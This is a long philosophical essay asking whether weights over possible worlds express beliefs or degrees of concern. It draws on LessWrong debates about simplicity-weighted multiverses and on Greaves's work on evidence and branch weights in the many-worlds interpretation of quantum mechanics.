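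Dai, commenting on Benya's post, explained why disputes of this kind tend to fade. The original case for Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that starts from a simplicity weighting, was that this weighting cannot be too far from the right one, even if it is not exactly right, provided a computer program could calculate the right weights. The predictions therefore converge after enough observations. The same holds between two simplicity weightings. If a program of ten binary digits can make the second group's computer imitate the first group's, then the second group gives every sequence of results at least 1/1,024 of the weight the first group gives it. Each result like the one at the collider reduces the second group's weight, relative to the first's, by a factor of nine. Three such results reduce it by a factor of 729, and four would reduce it by 6,561, which exceeds the limit of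 1,024, so the two groups can disagree this badly at most three times in a row. With a more realistic program of a thousand digits, they could do so about 315 times.

Kokotajlo's two groups would therefore end up making the same bets, whether their weights are beliefs or concerns. But this depends on both groups using simplicity weightings, which give at least a little weight to every computable world, so it doesn't apply to the woman who is listening for God.

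### What the objection proves

Kokotajlo's examples suggest that weights on worlds can rationalise any action, that no observation can refute a belief, and that fitting what we observe does not support a theory. These are separate claims, and his argument establishes some better than others.

The caring measure can rationalise a great deal, but not every action if the agent's utilities stay fixed. Suppose the walker in the umbrella example could also wear a thin hat, which is worth 7 to her if it stays dry and 2 if it rains. The hat beats the umbrella in the dry world and beats going without in the wet one, but no weights make it her best choice. If less than 0.4 of her concern is on the wet world, walking with nothing on her head is better than the hat, and if more than 0.4 is, the umbrella is better. At exactly 0.4, the hat is worth 5 and the others are worth 6. An onlooker who knows her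 utilities and sees her in the hat can conclude that she is not maximising with any weights. He can explain the hat only by supposing that her utilities are different from what he thought, and he has much more freedom to suppose that if her utilities can attach to whole histories of the world.

Garrabrant worried about the claim that no belief can be refuted. He wrote *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* because his view seemed to imply that people who disagree with him can't be wrong and merely care about different futures. His answer borrows the distinction in the theory of value between things we want for their own sake and things we want because we think they will help us get those. We can be wrong about whether they will help. In the same way, he says, a terminal belief simply expresses how much you care about various worlds, while an instrumental belief is one you hold because you think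 your terminal beliefs imply it.

Garrabrant's example is the bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who doesn't know it is bent assigns heads a probability of one half. She does so because she has a terminal belief in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, which leads her to expect coins to behave as they have before. Garrabrant says she is wrong because she has not considered that he chose this coin for a thought experiment. If she had applied her own principles properly, she would have been suspicious. But he adds that if her belief in Occam's razor is terminal, the razor itself could not be wrong.

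This still lets us count most of what we ordinarily call mistakes as mistakes. A person can overlook evidence, miscalculate, or fail to notice what her own weights imply, and other people can correct her. They can't correct her starting weights in this way. Garrabrant grants Kokotajlo this point, but they disagree about how much it matters. If weights are concerns, they aren't claims about how things are, so we should expect no observation to contradict them. Plain statements of fact are as refutable as ever. A complete search of the orbit shows that this solar system has no teapot, even to someone who has stopped caring about solar systems like this one.

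Kokotajlo's argument does prove his main conclusion, that a theory gets no credit for fitting our observations if its holders made it fit by adjusting how much they care about different worlds. He wrote that adding up to normality is not a point in the multiverse theory's favour, since the same move would make pretty much any set of beliefs do so. Garrabrant can't claim Bayesian support from our observations either, since he no longer assigns probabilities to worlds.

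Benya imagined that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. A commenter called Shmi asked whether people should draw the same conclusion if the voice said that they did not live in one, since this would be just as disorderly, and Benya agreed that they should. This need not repeat the psychiatrist's mistake of counting both an accusation and silence as signs of guilt, because there is a third possibility, that nobody hears a voice. Two incompatible announcements can both support a theory if it makes strange announcements in general more likely than its rivals do. But a multiverse without a measure doesn't make them likely or unlikely. It contains people who hear each announcement and people who hear nothing. Shmi thought that the announcement would be equally good evidence for God or a simulation, and would have bet heavily on a hallucination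 or a prank.

Kokotajlo also called the ease of the manoeuvre "a bad mark" against the theory. His argument doesn't show that, because an observation can fail to support a theory without counting against it. As the commenter who trusted appearances pointed out, an orderly world would favour a rival theory that did lead us to expect one, but only if we can say how probable an orderly world is on the multiverse theory, and Garrabrant denies that there is any such number. Kokotajlo allowed that other things might count in the theory's favour, and Benya thought they did. Benya considered it the least confused account of existence available, a judgement that doesn't depend on how orderly the world looks, but still wanted to spend time investigating the alternatives.

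### Holding an agent to its weights

A defender of the caring interpretation can say that Kokotajlo makes the problem look worse than it is by letting people choose their weights whenever they like. Once a person has settled how much she cares about each world, she can't make any choice she likes when something happens, because her weights and utilities already determine what she should do.

The following example adapts a contrast from a comment on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. One woman puts 0.99 of her concern on worlds where God never intervenes and 0.01 on worlds where he intervenes every week. Another spreads hers over worlds where he intervenes at random, in about one week out of a hundred. Each will pay one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if God intervenes next week. If he does, the first woman will pay up to a dollar for a ticket on the week after, because all her remaining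 concern is on worlds where he intervenes every week, while the second will still pay a cent. If he doesn't, the first will pay nothing for tickets from then on. Although the two women valued the first ticket equally, their weights commit them to behaving very differently after that week.

Weights can also commit people to things they would rather not do. Benya considered a plan for coping with the voice. Until you witness one obviously disorderly event, you act as if there is some real difference between existing and not existing, and try to understand what it might be. After such an event, you act on the multiverse theory. Under a strict simplicity weighting, preparing for the voice is pointless. If describing a world with the voice takes 500 extra binary digits, that world gets less than one part in 10^150 of the weight of the same world without it. But the plan seemed rather good to Benya,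 who concluded, as the post's title suggests, that nobody with Benya's intuitions likes simplicity that much. Benya tested and rejected a caring measure by judging a plan, without observing anything.

The reply is correct that a fixed measure rules things out, but it rules out only choices the agent might make, not anything she might see. If the first woman refuses to pay more than a cent after the intervention, that refutes our theory that she has those weights. But no week, quiet or otherwise, could show that she was wrong to have them.

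The reply also assumes that her weights were fixed beforehand, which Kokotajlo doubted in Garrabrant's case. He suspected that Garrabrant did not value simplicity and only wished he did, because it would make his theory elegant. Kokotajlo guessed that, before hearing of the problem, Garrabrant would have thought every world equally important. As a test, he imagined somebody proving that there is an objective measure and that it favours simple worlds. He was willing to bet that Garrabrant would rejoice and go back to valuing all worlds equally.

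Someone with an ordinary taste for simplicity would keep it after learning that simple worlds objectively have more weight. A man who likes simple tunes still likes them after learning that the radio mostly plays them, and he then has two reasons to turn it on. Similarly, if a simple world had 1,000 times the objective weight of a complicated one, and Garrabrant also cared 1,000 times as much about it, it would count a million times as much. Garrabrant replied that he would not count simplicity twice. He said each world has just one weight, which is subjective if nothing better is available, and an objective weight would replace it. This is consistent, and his behaviour would hardly change. But it also makes his concern for simple worlds look less like a liking for simplicity than a substitute for a missing fact, which Kokotajlo could fairly say he had suspected.

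It would help if something other than our own word limited our weights. Dai suggested, in the same discussion, that our brains may do so. They contain a finite amount of information, so the way we spread our care over the multiverse cannot differ too much from a simplicity weighting. This limit works in only one direction. A simplicity weighting gives some weight to whatever a finite mind cares about, which is why Dai thought that an agent with such a weighting would look fairly reasonable to us even if its values were wrong by our lights. But a finite mind can give no weight at all to most of what a simplicity weighting includes. For example, a person could care about "only worlds where God speaks tomorrow at 14:15", since that description is short enough to remember.

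Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought evolution probably explained why we meet so few people with Squark's weights. Creatures that expected something to happen because it had never happened before would have died out, leaving those that expected more of the same. Nesov admitted that he preferred this explanation to one involving magic in a bizarre world because his mind already favoured simplicity. Someone with different weights could reject the evolutionary explanation because of those weights.

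### The dogmatic believer

Ordinary believers can be just as stubborn. Bayes's rule specifies how people should change their probabilities but hardly limits the ones they start with. If someone starts by giving the teapot a probability of one, every update leaves it at one. If she then observes something to which she gave a probability of zero, the rule requires her to divide zero by zero, and she has no probabilities to act on. She is then in the same predicament as the woman at 14:16, whose acts all tied.

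The two also match if they are only close to certain. Suppose a believer thinks there is a one in a million chance that there is no teapot, and makes a series of observations that are each twice as likely if there is no teapot. After 20 of them, the odds have shifted by a factor of 2^20, slightly more than a million, and she starts betting against the teapot. Someone who put a millionth of her concern on worlds without a teapot would change sides after the same observation. So any complaint that concern lets people be stubborn applies equally to belief.

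Many Bayesians therefore add a rule against giving zero probability to anything that could be true. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. People who accept the caring interpretation can't give that reason, because a caring measure can't be mistaken. They could say instead that we ought to care at least a little about what happens to everyone. This principle is perhaps more attractive than Cromwell's, but it is a moral one, so rejecting it isn't necessarily unreasonable, though it may be callous.

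The real difference is in how we can criticise the two. The dogmatic believer says that there is a teapot in this solar system. If there isn't one, she is wrong, whether or not she ever finds out, and we can point out that people with less extreme probabilities have forecast the searches better. The same criticisms apply to the second group at the collider if its 0.1 was a probability. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. When the result occurred, the first group scored 0.01 and the second 0.81.

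Benya suggests how people whose weights are concerns could make forecasts too. Benya says it is fine for everyone to believe they live in a simple world, because this makes beliefs more accurate for the people who do live in one, and those people matter most. Applied to the collider, this means that the second group should choose the forecast with the lowest average score, weighted by its concern. A forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 in worlds with a tenth of its concern and 0.01 in the rest, for an average of 0.09. The first group's forecast of 0.9 would average 0.73 by the same weights. The second group should therefore forecast 0.1, exactly as if its concern were a probability. When the result occurs, the group will admit that its forecast was bad in this world, but say that it was aiming for accuracy in the worlds it cares about more.

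Someone who cares only about worlds with an orbiting teapot can say that an empty orbit happened in a world that didn't matter. A believer in the teapot can't say this, because she was trying to be accurate about the world she is in. A bad score there is a failure by her own standard, and a long run of bad scores gives her a reason to wonder whether she should have started with different probabilities. A strict subjectivist such as Bruno de Finetti, who denied that there are objective probabilities, would say that even then she had not violated any rule of rationality. On his view, a dogmatic believer is as free to choose her starting point as Garrabrant is, but she still has to call the empty orbit bad luck.

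## Is it a fault in a value that no observation can refute it?

If a man goes out for butter and the shop has none, that doesn't show he was wrong to want butter. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine but both lists have butter on them, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, while the detective's mistake is in his list, which he should correct. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

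Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should match the world, while desires are like the shopper's because people try to make the world match them. If values are like desires in this respect, nobody should expect an observation to refute one. A pacifist who reads about a war doesn't conclude that pacifism is false. Popper complained that no observation could refute Adler's psychology, but it would be silly to make the same complaint about kindness.

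Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a test. Roughly, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear when things look wet, while a desire for it to be dry tends to last and to make the person do something about it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this test gives the wrong answer in many cases. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road and still believes the road is dry. A woman who is sure that God exists may admit that the evil in the world makes it look otherwise, and stay sure. A fair-weather fan may want a football team to win only until it starts losing. Amending the test to require that the driver accept that the road is wet would make it circular, because accepting something is believing it, and belief is what the test was supposed to explain. Sobel and Copp conclude that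 direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor, though they don't doubt that beliefs and desires differ.

We can use the metaphor without defining belief by it. Their examples show that some beliefs persist despite contrary evidence and some desires change easily, so we can't tell whether a person's weights on worlds are beliefs or concerns just by watching whether they change in response to evidence.

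### One list, two uses

Decision theory normally gives beliefs and desires different roles. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis describes a view he calls Humean, after David Hume, on which only desires move us and we do what we believe will serve them. Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith, the best-known defender of this view today, calls it a dogma.

One of Garrabrant's readers gave the example of a student who wants to pass a history test and thinks studying would raise her chance from 60 to 80 per cent. Her wish to pass can't be false, but if half the students who study as she does fail, her estimate of 80 per cent is probably too high. Another reader replied that the percentages only turn a preference about tomorrow's test into a preference about what to do tonight. Studying is worth 0.8 of a pass, and not studying is worth 0.6. If that is all the percentages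 do, it hardly matters whether we call them beliefs or concerns.

But we also use percentages to say what will happen. Suppose Anscombe's shopper forgets the butter, and when his wife phones to ask what he bought, he reads her his list. The list still contains no mistake as an instruction to himself, but it is false as an answer to her question. The words are the same in both uses, so the direction of fit depends on what he uses the list for.

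No observation can refute Garrabrant's weights as long as he doesn't use them as forecasts. He can use them to decide whether to prepare for tomorrow's sunrise. But if he also uses them to tell someone how likely the sunrise is, he has made a forecast, and what happens that morning can count against it.

### The comparison with killing

Garrabrant conceded that his weights were objectively no better founded than the teapot believer's, but added that in the same sense there is no principled reason why killing is bad. From his point of view, killing really is bad, and not because he thinks so. To him, simple things really are more important in the same way, and would remain so if he changed his mind. He related this answer to a theory of ethics proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

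Garrabrant would refuse a drug that would make him approve of killing, because he would judge it by his present values, just as he does when he refuses to adopt the roulette gambler's weights. He doesn't need objective proof that killing is wrong to refuse the drug. So he can consistently hold that his weights lack an objective foundation and that the teapot believer cares about the wrong things.

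However, the claim that killing is wrong has never had to explain what we observe. Believing that murder is wrong doesn't lead someone to expect fewer murders, and a rising murder rate doesn't count against her belief. But the claim that simple worlds matter more replaces the claim that they are likelier, which gave people a reason to expect an orderly sky. So Kokotajlo didn't need to dispute the ethics to deny that a theory gains support when it fits the observations only because someone chose suitable values.

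Support for the multiverse would then have to come from somewhere else. Another commenter, Abram Demski, looked for it in Russell Standish's book *Theory of Nothing*, in which Standish tries to derive the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, from assumptions about an ideal observer. Demski thought a convincing derivation would be good evidence for a multiverse of all mathematical structures, since quantum mechanics is otherwise so strange. Standish's derivation didn't convince him, because it assumes the complex numbers in the equation instead of deriving them. But this is the right kind of evidence, since its strength doesn't depend on which worlds anyone cares about.

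Garrabrant's comparison might suggest another way for evidence to bear on a value. If simple worlds would still be important after he changed his mind, perhaps caring about them is just believing that they are important, and evidence can count against a belief. Lewis argued that desires can't be tied to beliefs about goodness so simply. Suppose an agent desires a plan to exactly the degree that she thinks it good, and learning that the plan will go ahead doesn't change how desirable she finds it. She starts by giving a probability of a quarter to each combination of good or bad and going ahead or abandoned. She then learns only that the plan is not both bad and abandoned. The other three combinations now have a probability of a third each, so her probability that the plan is good is two thirds. If she next learns that the plan will go ahead, that probability falls to a half. Her desire must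 then fall to a half to match her belief, but it must also stay at two thirds because learning that the plan will go ahead doesn't change it.

Philosophers still dispute this argument. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek think one can escape it by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. *Desire Expectation Invariance* rejects Lewis's assumption that a thing's desirability doesn't depend on whether it is true. Even if these replies succeed, the relevant evidence would be about what matters, which experiments in a particle collider don't provide.

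### Which beliefs are terminal?

*Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* likens Garrabrant's distinction between terminal and instrumental beliefs to the difference between axioms and what we deduce from them. The distinction lets him call other people mistaken when they reason badly or lack information. The woman who thinks his bent coin is fair is mistaken by her own standards, because she would change her mind if he showed her the coin.

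The distinction doesn't help when two people have the same information, make no deductive errors and still disagree. Suppose a statistician and a gambler have watched an unfamiliar coin land heads ten times in a row. The statistician uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of heads and divides by the number of tosses plus two, so she gives heads 11/12 on the next toss. The gambler thinks tails is due and gives heads 1/12. If the coin lands heads again, the statistician moves to 12/13 and the gambler to 1/13. The gambler has followed a consistent rule, and every new head makes him surer of tails. If his rule is terminal, Garrabrant can only conclude, as he had hoped not to, that the gambler cares about different futures.

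It also matters who decides which beliefs are terminal, since anyone could protect a belief by calling it terminal. We have a rough check for ordinary values. If a man says he loves money for its own sake but loses interest in it as soon as shops stop accepting it, he wanted it for what it could buy. Kokotajlo applies the same check to Garrabrant's concern for simplicity when he asks about an objective measure.

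### If somebody found the right measure

Garrabrant replied that an objective measure would replace his own weights, so he would not count simplicity twice. He compared discovering such a measure to learning that a moral code he had thought subjective was objectively correct. He would follow the code as before, though he might expect more people to follow it too.

This is a good answer if the objective measure gives how much each world matters. Killing doesn't become twice as wrong when we find a proof that it is wrong. But a measure could instead give how much of each world there is, and quantity does multiply with importance. A mother who cares ten times as much about her own children as about other people's has more reason to buy a big house if she has five children than if she has one. Garrabrant spoke of a proof that he *should* value worlds by the objective measure. He didn't explain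 why a measure of quantity should cancel a preference for simple worlds.

The dialogue in which he first set out his view makes this harder to explain. He says there that his preference for simple beginnings doesn't depend on any such measure. Even if our universe were the only thing that existed, he would still want happy creatures to arise from simple mathematical laws. Since he wants this for its own sake, his preference ought to survive the discovery of an objective measure.

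Garrabrant seems both to like interesting lives with simple origins and to want to weight all worlds evenly. He tries to weight them evenly by using a simplicity weighting, because it feels to him the closest thing to an even one. He says that if he learned of a correct measure, his sense of what is "uniform" would change with it. The liking may well be terminal, but the weighting he uses in his decisions serves the wish for evenness. By his own distinction, the weighting could therefore be mistaken if there is a correct measure. He believes that there isn't one, but this is a belief about what reality is like, so it isn't immune to refutation as values are.

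### Where would such a concern come from?

A commenter called cousin_it asked how anyone could have come to care about worlds according to their simplicity. If evolution gave us this measure, which of our ancestors, from bacteria to fish to monkeys, already had it? The commenter added that minds don't have to care this way, because an updateless agent can have any caring measure its builder likes. Garrabrant answered that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity where thinking that way works, and that even bacteria rely on chemistry staying the same.

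In cousin_it's view, this explained the wrong thing. Bacteria suit the environment they live in, not a mixture of all possible environments. Evolution resembles learning, and even if it began with a simplicity weighting, it has since absorbed a lot of information about one particular world, so there is no reason for each new mind to start from nothing. A polar bear is born to grow thick fur, with no concern for worlds where the Arctic is hot.

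Garrabrant suggested that he could just as well care only about worlds that contain him, since he can't affect the rest. But cousin_it pointed out that Garrabrant had said he cared about two worlds that don't contain him, the Game of Life and a more complicated variant of it. Garrabrant replied that his preferences about such worlds don't affect his decisions, so they bring no evolutionary disadvantage. This explains why evolution would not remove these preferences, but not how they arose, because natural selection can't favour a preference that doesn't affect behaviour.

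Such preferences might be a by-product of something useful. Another commenter, Kutta, accepted that people like simple laws because simple models are easier to remember and reason with, and thought this might contribute to a mathematician's sense of elegance. But Kutta thought our concern for people came from a separate source, the intuitions we evolved for dealing with those around us, which we extend to animals and might extend to aliens. Monkeys care about their companions without any idea of the underlying physics. On this account, evolution explains why we like simple laws and why we care about people, but not why anyone should multiply the two together.

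This means that Garrabrant can't cite evolution as independent evidence that he has the concern he reports. He may still have it. Through reflection, people acquire values that natural selection never gave their ancestors, and his may be one of them.

### People in complicated worlds

Under a simplicity weighting, adding 20 binary digits to a world's program makes whatever happens there count about a million times less. Kutta saw little sense in caring less about people because they run on "uglier physics". Kokotajlo felt the same. He could imagine that people in complicated worlds were less beautiful in some abstract way, but he thought he ought to help them if he could, and ought to feel bad if he didn't.

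Garrabrant said he was comparing two infinite collections of worlds, not placing one person's happiness above that of a million others. He denied that there is any fact about which collection is larger. We could match a million complicated worlds with each simple one, or a million simple worlds with each complicated one, and leave none out either way. Similarly, we could make odd numbers seem more or less common by counting in a different order. Anyone who calls Garrabrant's weights unfair must be using a measure of their own, and he asks why he should accept it.

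Kokotajlo called this retreating into "the impregnable swamp of infinity". A man who expects to win the lottery could defend himself the same way, since infinitely many copies of him will win in a big enough universe. The move does show that Garrabrant hasn't departed from a neutral way of counting, because there isn't one. But it helps him less when he must choose between two particular worlds. Suppose he can save one person in a simple world or a thousand people in a world whose program is 20 digits longer. We can count the people here, and he would still save the one under his weights. To deny that this is favouritism, he would have to rely on Dai's picture, in which far more strings of digits produce the simple world, and say that he is saving that one person a million times over. His critics would question whether those strings amount to extra people.

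Dai asked what Garrabrant based his measure on, and why. A fully updateless agent would already have a measure, but a human who wants to become such an agent has to get one from somewhere. Garrabrant replied that he based his on an intuition about caring for everyone equally. He admitted that this wasn't a satisfying answer, but thought it was as good as any he had seen to the question of where a utility function comes from.

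### Listening for the voice

Benya planned to act on the multiverse theory only after a voice had announced it to everyone on Earth. This plan gives us a way to test the weights by introspection. Benya thought the theory was more likely to be true, but that far more was at stake if it was false, because the difference between existing and not existing would then matter enormously.

Some invented numbers show how much concern for disorderly worlds this plan requires. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a real measure exists, in which case acting on that assumption is worth 80. There is a 90 per cent chance that none exists, in which case acting on the multiverse theory is worth 10. Acting on the wrong theory is worth nothing. If there is no measure, let s be the share of the agent's concern that falls on worlds where the voice soon speaks.

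| Plan | If there is a measure | If there is none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the multiverse theory throughout | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Act as if there is a measure throughout | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch on hearing the voice | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 × s = 9s | 8 + 9s |

Switching is the best plan only if s is more than one ninth. A strict simplicity weighting makes s almost zero, as we saw, so an agent with that weighting should act on the multiverse theory from the start. If these were the stakes, anyone who still preferred to wait for the voice would have to care about disorderly worlds far more than that weighting allows.

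Garrabrant's first reaction was the same as Benya's, but on reflection he thought perhaps he did care about simplicity that much. He suspected a feeling of diminishing returns had misled him. Many of the strings that begin with a short program never use their remaining digits, so they all produce the same world, and a million copies of one good thing seem worth less than a million different good things. He said that may be true within a world, but applying it to worlds that never interact could be a mistake.

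Benya replied that this missed the point. A world with a single obviously disorderly event still seemed "pretty simple" to Benya, however many digits it takes to describe. Benya also admitted that the plan matters only if the two theories recommend importantly different actions.

Kokotajlo could see Garrabrant's second thoughts as more evidence that Garrabrant was fitting his values to his theory. But people often give up a moral intuition after working out where it came from, and Garrabrant gave a reason for distrusting this one that doesn't depend on the multiverse theory being true. It is hard to say which of Garrabrant's reactions revealed what he really cared about. Dai, commenting on the same post, doubted that anyone could make progress on such questions without first understanding what it means for humans to have particular values, since we have no built-in utility function.

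## Can evidence test the many-worlds theory if branch weights measure only concern?

Garrabrant took his weights from his own intuitions about what matters. In quantum mechanics, physicists calculate weights from the theory, and some philosophers interpret these as degrees of concern. Someone who accepts this can't adjust the weights to suit what she has seen, so quantum mechanics may be where the caring interpretation is most likely to let evidence count.

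### One equation and many branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wave function, which can be a sum of several components, each with a number called its amplitude. An electron's wave function, for example, may combine "spin up" with "spin down", but a physicist who measures the spin sees only one of them. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the probability of a result as the squared size of its amplitude. An amplitude of about 0.95 for spin up means a probability of about 0.9. Experiments have confirmed predictions based on the rule to as many as 13 decimal places, as Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds*.

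Textbooks usually add that the measurement makes the wave function "collapse", leaving only the component the physicist sees. In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse, so that the wave function always obeys the same equation and the physicist and her instruments become part of the sum. One component contains a physicist who sees spin up, and another contains one who sees spin down. A process called decoherence soon stops the components from noticeably affecting each other, so each looks like an ordinary universe from the inside. These components are the branches, and a branch's weight is its squared amplitude.

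*A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) points out that the "many worlds" of this theory are all parts of a single world shaped like a branching tree. This fits our use of "world" to mean a complete way things could be. A physicist can be uncertain whether the real world branches, but if she knows that it does, and knows all its branches, there is no single future result left for her to be uncertain about.

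### How to act and what to believe

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what we would lose if we kept the branches but threw away their weights, and finds exactly two things.

One problem, which Greaves calls the practical problem, is how Everett's theory can guide action. Suppose Alice has to choose between a disaster on the spin-up branch and a disaster on the spin-down branch. Whichever she chooses, one of her successors will suffer the disaster and the other won't, so she has no grounds for choosing. The other problem, which Greaves calls the epistemic problem, is how evidence can support the theory. Physicists believe quantum mechanics largely because their results occur about as often as the Born rule predicts. But on Everett's theory every possible record of results occurs on some branch, and it is unclear why finding one of them should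 support the theory. Greaves notes that a theory of random events would have the same two problems if it specified which events were possible but not their chances.

To solve the practical problem, David Deutsch and David Wallace argued from principles of rational choice that someone who accepts Everett's theory must use the branch weights just as other people use probabilities. Greaves interpreted the weights as degrees of care in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). Alice cares about all her successors, but their interests can conflict, so she has to weigh them against each other. If the spin-up branch has a weight of 0.9 and the disaster is 100 units bad, its weighted badness is 0.9 × 100 = 90 on that branch and 0.1 × 100 = 10 on the spin-down branch. She chooses to have the disaster on the spin-down branch, as she would if she thought that spin up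 had a 90 per cent chance of being the only result.

Greaves did not think that Deutsch and Wallace had proved this. They assumed that Alice shouldn't mind how a device measures a quantity if the payoffs and the electron's state are the same. This is plausible if she is uncertain which result she will see, but in 2003 Greaves thought that Alice knows exactly what will happen to her. Greaves therefore suggested accepting the weighting as a basic principle of rationality.

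### Two rules for updating

Suppose Alice gives a probability of one half to Everett's theory and one half to a rival theory with only one branch. She is about to make a measurement with two possible results, E1 and E2. Everett's theory gives E1 a weight of 0.9 and E2 a weight of 0.1, while the rival gives each a chance of 0.5.

She sees E1. According to Everett's theory, E1 was certain to happen on some branch, so she might say that the theory gave it a probability of one. By Bayes's rule, her probability for the theory should then rise to

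(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

But E2 was also certain to happen on some branch, so seeing E2 would also have led her to 2/3. Greaves calls this rule naive conditionalization ("conditionalization" is the usual name for Bayesian updating). Alice makes the same mistake as the psychiatrist who counted both an accusation and silence as signs of guilt. This is possible only because she gave E1 and E2 a probability of 0.75 each, which adds up to 1.5.

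Under this rule, someone who started by giving Everett's theory a probability of one in a million would think it more likely than not after 20 such measurements, whatever the results. Greaves concludes that the rule is wrong. She adds that not only Everettians but anyone who gives a branching theory any credence needs a better rule, since they all have to update somehow. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly warns against counting our existence as strong support for Everett's theory just because some branch of tiny weight contains life.

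Greaves's own rule, extended conditionalization, uses the caring measure where Bayes's rule uses the probability of the result. Alice multiplies her probability for each theory by the weight or chance that theory gives to each result.

| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everett's theory | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Rival | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| New probability of Everett's theory | 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 |

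E1 now supports Everett's theory and E2 counts against it. If Alice makes ten measurements and sees E1 nine times, her probability for the theory rises to about 98 per cent. If she sees E1 only five times, that probability falls to about 0.6 per cent.

A theory on which E1 had an ordinary 90 per cent chance of being the only result would have gained or lost just as much. Alice therefore can't use these measurements to find out whether Everett was right about the other branches. Greaves only wants to show that the evidence for quantum mechanics is still evidence for it on Everett's interpretation.

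The rule works because the theory, not Alice, sets the weights. If she could choose her concerns after the measurement, she could put them all on the branch where she finds herself. Whatever she saw would then have a weight of one, and she would be back at 2/3 every time. Greaves rules this out with the principle that a rational person who accepts a theory with branch weights must care about the branches in proportion to those weights. Kokotajlo's complaint about freely chosen weights therefore doesn't apply to Alice, who has to count E2 against Everett's theory however much she likes the theory.

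### From concern to belief

It is still odd that how much Alice cares about a branch should affect what she believes about physics. Greaves begins her defence by treating the choice of an updating rule as a decision. Before the measurement, Alice can decide what to believe after each result. Her rule must give the same beliefs after E1 whether the universe is branching or ordinary, because the two cases will look the same to her.

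Greaves then adapts an argument about betting. Suppose Alice plans to update naively, but sets her prices before the measurement by the numbers in the table. She sells a bookmaker two tickets at prices she considers fair, each paying a dollar if Everett's theory is true. They will cancel the first sale, at 64.3 cents, unless she sees E1, and the second, at 16.7 cents, unless she sees E2. After the measurement, she thinks either ticket is worth 66.7 cents, so the bookmaker sells the remaining one back to her at that price. She has lost 2.4 cents if she saw E1 and 50 cents if she saw E2, whichever theory is true. Greaves shows that a bookmaker can do this to anyone who departs from her rule.

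Greaves admits that nobody could settle such bets without a trustworthy god to tell them which theory was true, and that losing money isn't the same as being unreasonable. She thinks the bets prove, at most, that Alice's plans don't fit together.

Her other main argument uses accuracy instead of money. We can score Alice's probability for Everett's theory as we scored the forecasts at the collider, by squaring its distance from the truth. Alice's average penalty over the four cases in the table is 0.20 if she follows Greaves's rule, 0.25 if she ignores the result and stays at one half, and 0.28 if she updates naively. Greaves and Wallace had proved that conditionalization always gives the best average in ordinary cases, and the same proof works here because the branch weights enter the sum in the same way as chances.

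But the average means something different when the weights measure concern. If Everett's theory is true, Alice's probability for it drops to 0.17 on the branch where she sees E2. If E2 had had a 10 per cent chance of happening, we would say she had been unlucky. Here one of her successors is certain to be misled, and the rule allows this because that successor's branch matters less. Benya justified belief in simple worlds in much the same way, by arguing that it is accurate for the people who matter most.

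Greaves credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with a related objection. How much Alice cared about a branch yesterday seems irrelevant to what she should believe today, when she is on that branch. Some of our evidence also comes from measurements made before we were born, when we could not have cared about any branch.

Greaves replies that after the measurement, but before Alice looks at the result, Alice really is uncertain which branch she is on. It therefore makes sense for her to have a probability of being on each, and we only have to explain why these probabilities should match the weights. People who believe in chance face the same demand. They think that someone who knows a result has a 90 per cent chance should be 90 per cent confident of it, and they usually accept this rule, which David Lewis called the Principal Principle, without argument. Greaves thinks it is unfair to ask more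 of an Everettian. The arguments about Alice's plans then show that her concerns before the measurement agree with her beliefs after it.

This is a good reply to Maudlin, but it relies on more than concern. Alice's evidence now bears on the theory because the weights determine how confident she should be about where she is. The comparison with chance also persuades only people who accept the Principal Principle as basic. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds it absurd to treat the link between branch weight and belief as a basic norm of rationality, and he says the same about the link between chance and belief.

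### Learning the weights from results

In the example, Alice knew which weights Everett's theory assigned. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold, 2008) gives a more general account, for someone who doesn't assume that any branching theory is true. Greaves said in a talk on this work, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), that the account builds on the decision theory of Savage and de Finetti, which doesn't depend on any particular physics.

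On their account, people can learn branch weights from the frequency of results just as they learn chances. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant* gives the formula for chances. If a result has turned up M times in N trials, the probability of the hypothesis that its chance is p becomes proportional to

p^M × (1 − p)^(N − M) × (the hypothesis's prior probability)

When N is large, nearly all the probability goes to values of p close to M/N. Suppose one hypothesis gives E1 a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.7. If Alice sees E1 in 70 of 100 measurements, the results favour the second hypothesis by nearly five million to one.

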